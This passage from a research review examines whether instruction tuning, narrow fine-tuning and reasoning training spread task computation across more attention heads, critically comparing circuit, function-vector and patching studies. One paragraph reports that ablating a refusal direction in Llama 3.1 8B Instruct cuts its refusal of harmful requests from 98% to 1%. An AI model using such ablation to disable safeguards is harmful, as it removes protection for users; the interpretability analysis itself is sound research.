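Davidson and colleagues also argue that learning from examples is more basic to these models than following instructions. Part of their evidence is that instruction heads score higher on examples than example heads do on instructions. In base Llama 3.2 3B, the averages are 0.29 and 0.18 percentage points of probability. But the best heads for examples score much higher than the best heads for instructions. As a share of the best heads' scores on the same kind of prompt, the instruction heads reach 21% on examples and the example heads reach 50% on instructions. Dividing this way reverses the order in all four models for which they give the scores, so this part of the argument depends on using raw scores. Their other evidence is that function vectors usually worked better when they combined instruction heads with example outputs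 than when they combined example heads with instruction outputs.

### Do the head scores become more even?

Instruction scores are lower than example scores and less concentrated in a few heads. Depending on the model, the top 20 heads for examples score on average 2.1 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions. This ratio shrinks when more heads are included. In base Llama 3.2 3B, it is 5.4 among the top 10 heads and 2.6 among the top 100, so example scores fall off faster. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe instruction processing as more diffuse.

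The difference between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples already exists in the base models, most clearly in OLMo 2. Among the top 100 heads in base OLMo 2, the median score is about twice as high for instructions as for examples, compared with 1.2 times as high in the final model. A researcher who studied only post-trained models and found that instructed tasks rely on many weak heads could easily attribute this to training when the prompt format had caused it.

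Whether post-training makes instruction scores more even is a separate question. For the two main model pairs, Davidson and colleagues report average scores, given here in percentage points of probability.

| | Llama 3.2 3B, base | Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 instruction heads, on instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
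| Top 20 example heads, on instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Median of all heads, on instructions | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

The top instruction heads became 2.0 times as strong in the 3B model and 2.4 times as strong in the 8B model. The median head became 4.0 times as strong in the 3B model, which would suggest that strength became more even across heads, but only 1.5 times as strong in the 8B model, which would suggest the reverse. The median is a poor guide, though, because some heads have negative scores, and a median near zero partly reflects helpful and harmful heads balancing out.

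The ratio of example scores to instruction scores is a better check because it is available for all five model families. Dividing the ratio for the top 10 heads by the ratio for the top 100 shows how much more steeply example scores fall than instruction scores. A value of 1 would mean both fall equally fast.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.12 | 1.89 |
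| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.20 | 2.00 |

These ratios fell in all five families after post-training. They would have risen if post-training had flattened the instruction scores and left the example scores unchanged. Either the instruction scores became more concentrated in the top heads or the example scores became more spread out, but we can't tell which from the ratios. In OLMo 2, the ratio was still 2.18 after SFT and fell to 1.98 after DPO, so most of the change came with preference training.

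This is moderate evidence against spreading. Davidson and colleagues ran each condition once per model and task, and they averaged the scores over tasks before ranking the heads. A head that matters a lot for translation but not for the other tasks would have a low average score. If instruction tuning had spread each task onto heads that only that task uses, this analysis would probably miss it. Calculating an effective number of heads for each task separately would resolve the question.

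### SFT and DPO improve the instruction vectors

Across the four OLMo 2 checkpoints, accuracy with the instruction vector rises after SFT and again after DPO, while the final reinforcement learning stage makes little difference. Accuracy with an instruction in the prompt hardly changes over the same stages (82% for the base model, 84% after SFT, 83% after DPO and 84% for the final model). The improvement in the vectors is therefore not just a result of the model getting better at the tasks. The base model's high accuracy is less surprising given that OLMo 2's mid-training data included instructions.

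These results are also hard to reconcile with a large spread. If training had divided the task signal among many more heads, the best 20 would carry a smaller share of it and their sum should work less well, but it works better. A stronger signal could still hide some spreading. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice sometimes helped as much as adding an instruction vector and an example vector together, so a longer vector can be more effective without containing anything new.

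They then added the vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B improved substantially, nearly matching the accuracy of their post-trained versions with the same vectors. The two Llama 3.2 base models, which Meta trained partly by distillation from larger models, changed little or got slightly worse. Stolfo and Nushi also found that transferred steering vectors can improve base models. In the three models where transfer worked, the later layers must already have been able to turn the vector into an answer. Post-training seems to have improved the earlier step of producing a good vector from an instruction, which needn't involve new heads for carrying out the task.

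### Counting heads that decode to the name of the task

Yang and colleagues select heads in a different way. They multiply a head's output by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final state of the residual stream, and list the ten tokens with the highest scores. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 gives "cities" and "towns" when the prompt asks for a capital, and "companies" and "firms" when it asks who makes a product. Yang and colleagues call such a head a lexical task head. It has to meet two conditions:

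- On a given prompt, at least one of the ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task.
- This happens on at least 10% of the prompts that set the task in the same style, by instruction or by example.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and for examples. Davidson and colleagues found little overlap, but their method picks out different heads. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads were largely separate sets, so a model can represent a task in both ways at once.

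The lexical task heads affect answers. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' outputs over prompts that state the task, scaled the averages up, and patched them into prompts that contained only the subject, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from the same heads on a related task, such as naming a currency, had much less effect, so the effect depended on the content of the outputs and not just on the choice of heads.

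In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which have 1,024, 784 and 672 attention heads. The base models already have lexical task heads, but fewer than the tuned versions on most of the 17 tasks. The sets of heads largely overlap between versions, and patching has a comparable effect in both. They don't summarize the size of the difference in head counts.

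### Why the count can rise without spreading

This is the most direct evidence that instruction tuning brings more heads into a task. But it counts heads above a threshold, and such a count can rise when a signal gets stronger. Making a head's whole output larger would not change this count, because its top ten tokens would stay in the same order. But if the part of the output that represents the task grows relative to the rest, the word "city" can move from fifteenth place to eighth. The 10% rule adds another cutoff. Suppose four heads decode to a task word on 60%, 30%, 9% and 8% of prompts in the base model, and on 65%, 35%, 12% and 11% after tuning. The count doubles from two to four, while the participation ratio of those percentages rises only from 2.5 to 2.6.

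Yang and colleagues provide evidence that the count can change in this way without training. In a single model, both the number of lexical task heads and the size of their outputs increased with the number of worked examples in the prompt. They saw a similar effect in what they call retrieval heads, which act later in the computation and whose outputs decode to the answer itself. When they scaled up the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads passed the test for producing the right answer. If a clearer prompt can add heads to the count, so can training that makes a model respond more strongly to the same prompt.

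The patching results are consistent with two explanations. The heads that qualify only after tuning may contribute very little, in which case the computation hasn't spread in any important sense. Or more heads may now share about the same total effect, which would be real spreading. Patching only the heads that both versions have in common, and then only the additional ones, would distinguish these explanations. Repeating the count at several thresholds would also help distinguish them. Yang and colleagues show that stricter thresholds give fewer heads in Llama 3.1 8B, but a difference between the base and tuned models would mean little if it disappeared when the threshold was set at 5% or 20% of prompts.

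Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a seemingly important component may only be collecting or amplifying signals from earlier in the network. They propose intervening on the weights of two related models instead of their activations. Here, that would mean copying the tuned weights of one of the additional heads into the base model. If the head then decodes to the task word, its own weights were responsible. If it doesn't, it was probably passing on a stronger signal from earlier layers.

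### Is there one mechanism for following instructions?

If instruction tuning created a general mechanism for following instructions, every instructed task would appear to use that mechanism's heads in addition to its own. This would happen even if the heads specific to naming capitals or translating hadn't changed. Researchers disagree about whether such a mechanism exists.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, argued that models' internal states contain a general "instruction-following dimension" that predicts whether a response will comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested this idea on nine tasks, from writing a sentence of a given length to producing valid JSON or a positive review. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish responses that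 followed the instruction from those that didn't. They trained one kind of probe on a single task and another on all nine together.

| Model | Mean accuracy of the nine single-task probes | Mean accuracy of the general probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Probes trained on one task usually did poorly on others, with some exceptions among related tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that removing the directions the general probe relied on barely affected most single-task probes. They conclude that following instructions means coordinating many separate skills.

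Their results make one shared compliance signal less likely, but provide little evidence about which components carry out the instructions. A probe for valid JSON can succeed by detecting braces in the response, whether or not the model uses that information. The removal experiment measures only the accuracy of other probes, so it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour would change. Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that the probes were near chance before the response began, which they interpret as a lack of advance planning. If both correct and incorrect responses came from a prepared dataset, as their examples suggest, this result was guaranteed, because the activations at that point couldn't indicate which response would follow. All three models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning created or changed any of this.

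In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) did include base models, comparing the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B on eight tasks. Some tasks paired the same question with different instructions, such as giving an animal's colour or saying whether it can fly. They saved the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ended the instruction. They then inserted it at a filler token in front of the bare question, one or two layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking. Certain layers worked much better than others, in the base models too. The models therefore form a usable summary of an instruction before they reach the question.

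This doesn't conflict with *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, in which Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that instructions hardly change the task information at the tokens of the text being evaluated. The summary can form early and take effect only when the model starts to answer. Head counts therefore depend on which token positions are measured. Davidson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues recorded heads only at the last token of the prompt, so they would miss a head that helps build the summary earlier.

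Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe the summaries in post-trained models as more "spread-out" over layers than those in base models, and infer that post-trained models depend on more complex interactions between components. They base the claim on a comparison of heat maps, but their lists of the ten strongest layer combinations give it little support. For the 1B model, those combinations involve fewer layers after SFT than before on five of the eight tasks, and more on three. On three tasks, all ten combinations after SFT are within the last four of the model's 16 layers. The weaker combinations may still be more widely spread. But the experiment patches the whole residual stream, which at any layer contains the output of every earlier head, so even a clear spread over layers would not show how many heads were involved.

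They also report that patching two layers together often has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the task about flying, for example, layers 3 and 7 of the 1B model work much better as a pair. If this holds generally, it is another reason, besides self-repair, not to rely on testing one component at a time. But their significance test is not convincing, because it gives about the same result when a layer is paired with itself, even though a positive effect can't be more than twice its own size.

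To see what happens after the summary forms, Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed the strongest attention links through the 1B models. Most instructions activated nearly the same heads in the first two layers, but the active heads in later layers differed by task. They interpret this to mean that a common set of early heads forms the summary, and the summary then determines which task-specific circuit is used. This would fall between one general mechanism and many separate ones. A linear classifier could also distinguish the eight tasks' summaries with more than 98% accuracy in both base and post-trained models, so post-training did not create the distinctions between tasks.

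They also say that the summaries can't select circuits without instruction tuning. The transfer experiments by Davidson and colleagues count against this. Base OLMo 2 7B performed tasks when it received function vectors from its post-trained version, and it followed instructions with 82% accuracy without those vectors. The path tracing used only 1B models and no interventions, so it can't show that the later heads in a base model are unable to respond to a summary. Adding the SFT model's summary to the base model and checking whether the same later heads become active would test the claim directly.

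## Does fine-tuning keep the base model's circuits?

Base models can do many tasks from plain text, without instructions. For these tasks, researchers can find a circuit in the base model and check whether the fine-tuned model still uses it. Since 2024, researchers have usually concluded that fine-tuning strengthens the existing circuit. Later comparisons mostly support this for general instruction tuning. The clearest evidence that fine-tuning adds components comes from models trained on one narrow task.

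### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is a major source of the idea that tuning strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. The task was entity tracking. A prompt says what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

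"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compares the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that chatbot users had shared. Goat's developers trained it on arithmetic problems using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. FLoat's training used the same arithmetic data but updated all the weights. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the training data had nothing to do with boxes.

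Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, which changes what one component passes to another along a single connection. Working backwards from the answer, they identified groups of heads with different jobs. Twenty "position detectors" find the right box's position in the list, and seven "position transmitters" carry that information to the last token. Forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer. Five more heads read the structure of the sentence in a way that remains unclear. The total is 72 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it matters.

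They then kept only these 72 heads and all the MLP blocks in each model, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
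| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so these heads matter in all four models. In Vicuna, they account for nearly all the accuracy. But Vicuna is only one point better at the task than Llama-7B, so there was little improvement that could have come from new heads. Prakash and colleagues also didn't search for a separate circuit in Vicuna. Their result shows that the old heads are still enough, but other heads could have learned to do the same thing.

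In Goat and FLoat, the base model's circuit outperforms the full Llama-7B, so the same heads, with the MLP blocks, have become more effective. The circuit still scores 9 or 10 points below the full fine-tuned models, which means something outside the 72 heads must account for the difference.

### Did arithmetic training add heads?

Prakash and colleagues ran the search again in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They concluded that fine-tuning had added components that do the same jobs as the old ones. These head counts are not comparable with Llama-7B's 72, so they are not strong evidence of spreading. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. The researchers started with the 90 best heads in Llama-7B and the 200 best in each arithmetic-tuned model, then pruned those that contributed little. This removed 20% of the starting heads in Llama-7B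 and 12.5% in the other two, so most of the difference between 72 and 175 was there before pruning.

Testing each circuit in the other models is more informative. Goat's larger circuit raises accuracy in Goat from 0.73 to 0.81. In Llama-7B, the same circuit raises it from 0.66 to 0.77, a bigger gain that takes the base model above its normal accuracy. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. If so, many of the extra heads could already help in the base model, and the search in Llama-7B left them out because 72 heads were enough to match the whole model. FLoat's circuit, by contrast, improves accuracy by 10 points in FLoat but by only 3 in Llama-7B, as one would expect if training had made the extra heads more useful.

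Goat's and FLoat's larger circuits don't fully contain Llama-7B's either. Only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit have the same role in Goat's, and 54 do in FLoat's.

Another experiment points toward more redundancy. Removing all the value fetchers from the full model left an accuracy of 0.19 in Llama-7B, 0.41 in Goat and 0.51 in FLoat. The fine-tuned models kept more of their accuracy even though they lost 68 heads each, compared with 40 in Llama-7B. Backup heads could explain this, as Prakash and colleagues note. But the groups removed from Goat and FLoat each left out 13 of Llama-7B's original value fetchers. If those 13 heads still fetch values, they could explain the higher accuracy instead. Removing the combined set of value fetchers from every model would give a fairer comparison.

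To find out which step had improved, the researchers inserted the outputs of heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B as it read the same prompt. The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. The base model can therefore use the improved signals without any other change. However, the inserted outputs came from the larger circuits, so they included the outputs of the extra heads and any improvements from earlier layers. The experiment therefore locates a better signal but doesn't show how many heads had to change to produce it.

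### Knowledge conflicts: the same heads with a different balance

General instruction tuning can change behaviour a lot without changing which attention heads matter most. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a prompt contradicts something they know. A typical prompt is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can follow the prompt and answer "basketball", or rely on its memory and answer "soccer". Earlier researchers had traced this choice to "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which promote the remembered one, though many heads do some of both.

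The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 764 to 870 prompts, giving both versions the same plain text. The instruction-tuned versions followed a false statement in the prompt much less often, but only when the statement was short and unsupported. When the same statement appeared in a longer passage with made-up evidence, every model followed it at least 88% of the time.

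Pandere and colleagues scored each head by how strongly a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, and they also replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the false statement, base | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Follows the false statement, instruct | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
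| Top 10 heads in common | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Top 50 edges in common | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Fall after ablating five context heads, base | 31 points | 41 points | 83 points |
| Fall after ablating five context heads, instruct | 10 points | 12 points | 34 points |

Ablating five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average, so the context heads have a specific effect. These five heads account for nearly as much of the behaviour after instruction tuning as before. As a share of each model's starting rate, ablating them removed 46% of context-following in base Llama and 38% in its instruct version, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The drop in points is much smaller after tuning, but the instruction-tuned models follow the false statement less often to begin with, so their rate has less room to fall. The small declines in share could reflect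 some spreading, but not much.

Pandere and colleagues describe tuning as gating, meaning that it changes the strength of existing heads instead of building a new circuit. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory. The edges changed more than the heads, especially in Qwen.

The test was designed to distinguish gating from rewiring, and it could not detect whether more heads had become involved. If the same ten heads remained the strongest while thirty weaker ones began to contribute, the overlap would still be perfect. The ablation results are better evidence against spreading, because new contributors would reduce the share that five heads control. But these results cover only one kind of conflict, mostly about athletes and their sports, in fairly small models.

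Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied a different bias in larger models and came closer to measuring concentration. Their paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examines anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. They put a sentence about a slot machine before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the number in that sentence strengthened the matching wrong answer relative to the right one. After instruction tuning, this effect was about three times as large in Qwen2.5 7B and 4.5 to 6.5 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

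Owusu and colleagues then kept larger and larger portions of the circuit and plotted how much of the effect each portion recovered. The area under this curve is close to 1 if a small portion recovers nearly everything. With EAP-IG, the area changed very little after tuning. In Qwen, it went from 0.965 to 0.966 for high numbers and from 0.971 to 0.962 for low numbers. In Llama, it went from 0.971 to 0.953 for high numbers and from 0.936 to 0.915 for low numbers. The signal became several times stronger, but its concentration stayed about the same. However, the measure is not very sensitive, since half of the possible area comes from circuits that keep more than half the edges. They also found that small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and tuned models, so tuning did change which connections mattered most.

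### Facts and truthfulness carry over, but refusal only partly does

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on four properties, including where they store facts. They asked each model to label statements as true or false, using pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They then copied the residual stream from the true statement into the false one, at one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved toward "true".

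The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base and instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The Tülu 3 SFT model, built on the same base, gave similar results. This is good evidence that the main locations didn't move, but it can't rule out a wider spread of small effects. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which would hide many weak new contributions. Their experiment also patches the whole residual stream, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues' does, so it can't show how many heads or neurons were involved.

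Copying activations between models revealed a difference that the maps did not show. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use. By contrast, the improved head outputs from Goat and FLoat worked when copied into Llama-7B. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possibility is that copying a whole residual stream also transfers other changes, such as a new way of preparing the answer, that copying a few head outputs does not.

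The researchers also looked for a "truthfulness direction", the difference between the average activation on true statements and the average on false ones. A classifier based on the base model's direction classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as one based on the instruct model's own direction, with a gap of under 4 percentage points on all six test datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations flipped its true-or-false answers as effectively as adding the instruct model's own direction.

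Refusal gave a different result when its direction was computed in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Removing the direction from the Tülu 3 SFT model reduced it to 36%.

Adding the base direction to the SFT model still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 1% normally. In the instruct model, adding it produced refusals only 8% of the time. The base model refused just 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent a harmful topic rather than a decision to refuse. If so, post-training would have to connect the topic to the refusal.

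A change of direction doesn't show that computation has spread across more components, because a few heads or many could write either direction into the residual stream. The intervention on the instruct model suggests that refusal there depends heavily on a single direction, however many components produce it.

### Training on one task makes the circuit larger

The clearest case of a growing circuit comes from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* by Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, making up to 100 passes through 6,360 sentences. At several points during training, they repeated the manual circuit search that other researchers had used on this model. Before fine-tuning, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.55.

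To measure what the new components added, they ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model and compared its logit difference with that of the newly discovered circuit. The last column below gives the gap as a fraction of the new circuit's logit difference.

| Epochs | Logit difference, whole model | Circuit's share of the network | Logit difference due to added components | Share due to added components |
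|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.92% | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 1.95% | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.98% | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 2.25% | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 2.68% | 0.41 | 2% |

The circuit became 40% larger between the first epoch and the hundredth, yet the added components' share of the effect fell from 19% to 2%. The task spread to more components but became more dependent on the original circuit, as measured by net contribution. This measure could understate the change, because new heads that favour the right name and new heads that oppose it would partly cancel out.

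Chhabra and colleagues call the process amplification and attribute it to several changes. The original heads became more effective. The main name-copying head, for example, paid less attention to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly. New heads appeared that did the same things as existing ones. Some backup heads also began to contribute regularly. The direct contribution of one of them, head 10 in layer 10, rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits after three epochs. This head doesn't count as an addition in the table because it was already in the original circuit as a backup. Its larger contribution could still have spread the computation more evenly, depending on how much the main heads' contributions grew.

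Heads that oppose the right answer also became stronger, although training a model to get the names right might be expected to weaken them. Chhabra and colleagues point to earlier evidence that these heads contribute to self-repair.

They measured self-repair directly for the main name-copying head and found that it grew with training until an abrupt shift. They suggest that the number of backup heads had increased, perhaps because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this explanation. They measured self-repair in logits rather than as a share of the head's direct effect, so it could have risen just because the model's whole signal grew more than sevenfold over the 100 epochs.

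Even when GPT-2 small was trained on wrong answers, most of the change was within the original circuit. Five epochs of training it to give the repeated name moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The heads that had copied the right name now copied the wrong one, and the heads that had opposed the right name now opposed the wrong one. A few additional heads also took part.

Chhabra and colleagues also examined models with broader training, including a version of GPT-2 tuned on Dolly, a set of instructions and responses. It had a logit difference of 5.39 and a circuit covering 1.95% of the network. Training for one epoch on a mixture of about 213,000 children's stories and the name-completion sentences gave a logit difference of 13.51 and a circuit covering 1.92%. The signal can therefore become nearly four times as strong without a noticeably larger circuit.

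### A new training objective changes more

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, so a circuit that helped with this in pretraining can continue to help. Some developers change the objective by converting an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. This model starts from text with missing tokens and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. This kind of post-training is unusual, but it shows what a larger reorganization of circuits looks like.

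In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B with their diffusion versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. They used 500 examples per task that both models in a pair answered correctly, and kept the 1,000 strongest edges in each model.

How much of the circuit survived depended on the task. On name completion, which a model can solve by reading from left to right, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 of the 1,000 edges. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of random edges outside the shared set left it at 92%. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, they shared only about 16 edges, and the important computation moved much closer to the input. For a rough comparison, the base and instruct models that Pandere and colleagues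 tested shared about 520 to 640 of their top 1,000 edges.

Individual components were also less specialized in the diffusion models. Kong and colleagues decoded the outputs of important components into tokens, much as Yang and colleagues did with heads, and measured how strongly the outputs favored particular tokens. This measure fell from 3.1 in Qwen to 0.09 in Dream on a task about choosing a later year, and from 3.1 to 0.04 on one about filling in a missing phrase. Llama 2's components were less specialized to begin with, so its diffusion version had less specialization to lose. On name completion, though, another measure of specialization fell sharply in both pairs of models.

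This is the best evidence in these studies that post-training makes single components less dominant, but it is indirect. A component can have a large effect on the answer without pointing to a recognizable token, especially if later components transform its output. The study also kept exactly 1,000 edges in every model, so it can't show whether the circuits became larger. The diffusion models differed in training data as well as objective, so the objective may not be the only cause.

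### When do circuits grow?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier researchers found strengthened circuits because they used tasks that the models already did well, or trained on general data. Wang and colleagues instead trained models on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models initially did badly. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its heads and MLP blocks, and most of the edge changes were in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit largely by reconnecting existing components.

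Their method makes some of this difference unavoidable. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so components will usually change less than edges. They also kept 5% of the edges at every checkpoint, so they couldn't measure whether the number of edges grew. When a base model usually gets the answer wrong, the circuit found in it explains how it produces wrong answers, so there may have been no working circuit for fine-tuning to preserve.

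The size of the change in behaviour doesn't seem to determine whether fine-tuning keeps the base model's circuit. Instruction tuning reduced context-following by 41 to 50 percentage points in Pandere and colleagues' models, yet the same few heads still controlled the behaviour. Whether the base model can already produce the desired answer may matter more. In a knowledge conflict, it has both "basketball" and "soccer" available, and training only has to change which one it outputs. Getting better at tracking boxes or doing arithmetic requires a more accurate computation, and additional components might help with that. This would explain why Vicuna needed nothing beyond the old circuit while Goat and FLoat did, but three models are weak evidence for a general rule.

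Narrow task training and general instruction tuning also differ greatly. Over 100 epochs, Chhabra and colleagues showed GPT-2 small 636,000 examples of one sentence pattern. Every update trained the same computation, yet the circuit grew by only 40%. Tülu 3's instruction tuning used more prompts, but they covered many subjects and skills, so only a small part of the training bears on any particular task. Growth after narrow training is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning also makes circuits grow. Goat and FLoat fit neither description, because their training was narrow but on a different task from the one the researchers tested.

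Vicuna would be a good model for testing whether general tuning enlarges the circuit, because its base model has already been studied. Researchers could search for the circuit in Llama-7B and Vicuna separately, starting with 200 heads in each and applying the same pruning rule. If Llama-7B also had a circuit of around 175 heads, the apparent growth in Goat and FLoat would mostly be an artifact of the search.

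## Does training for reasoning bring in more components?

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. Developers train them to do this in two main ways. The first is supervised training on worked solutions, called reasoning traces. A stronger model usually writes the traces, and the training is then also called distillation. The second is online reinforcement learning, usually with a checker. Studies of the two methods suggest that supervised training brings more new attention heads into the circuit, and that reinforcement learning makes the use of existing connections more even. The second finding has better support, but it concerns whole attention and MLP blocks, not individual heads.

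### Counting new heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked attention heads through both kinds of training. Their main baseline was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialized in mathematics. They trained one copy on OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of reasoning traces, and others with GRPO, either on the same problems or on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also examined a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 model. The main baseline was already instruction-tuned, so comparisons with it show the effect of reasoning training on a post-trained model, not on a base model.

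Park and colleagues built a circuit every 100 training steps, using problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, kept the 5,000 strongest and then dropped any below a threshold. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. An emergent head may therefore have already contributed in the baseline, but too weakly to make the cutoff.

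The baseline's circuit has 56 heads. Distillation added 32 new heads and supervised training added 34, while the two GRPO runs added 19 and 20. These counts don't subtract the baseline heads that dropped out. About two-thirds of the baseline's heads stayed after distillation, so the circuit grew by about a quarter, to roughly 69 heads, nearly half of them new.

In supervised training, about half of the heads that emerged had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues mention only one new head in the circuit at step 2,500 of one GRPO run, so the figure of 19 is probably a total across checkpoints. If so, the two methods differed more at the end of training than they do in the totals.

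Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries out heads and keeps those that raise the reward. But heads close to the cutoff would also enter and leave the circuit if their scores changed slightly. In pretraining, which involved no reward, He and colleagues found that circuit size changed between most neighbouring checkpoints of nearly equal accuracy.

The training settings may explain part of the difference. The learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training and 10⁻⁶ for the main GRPO run, so each supervised update could move the weights much further. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO doesn't always add only a few heads. At an even lower rate, it brought many heads into the circuit of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with, needed broader changes.

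More heads did not mean better reasoning. After supervised training, the Qwen model introduced more mistakes than it corrected, often because it replaced a short calculation with a long, roundabout one.

### Do the new heads matter?

Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads contribute to reasoning by setting the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the baseline's circuit and to heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. AMC is an easier mathematics contest than AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

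| Distilled model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
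| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

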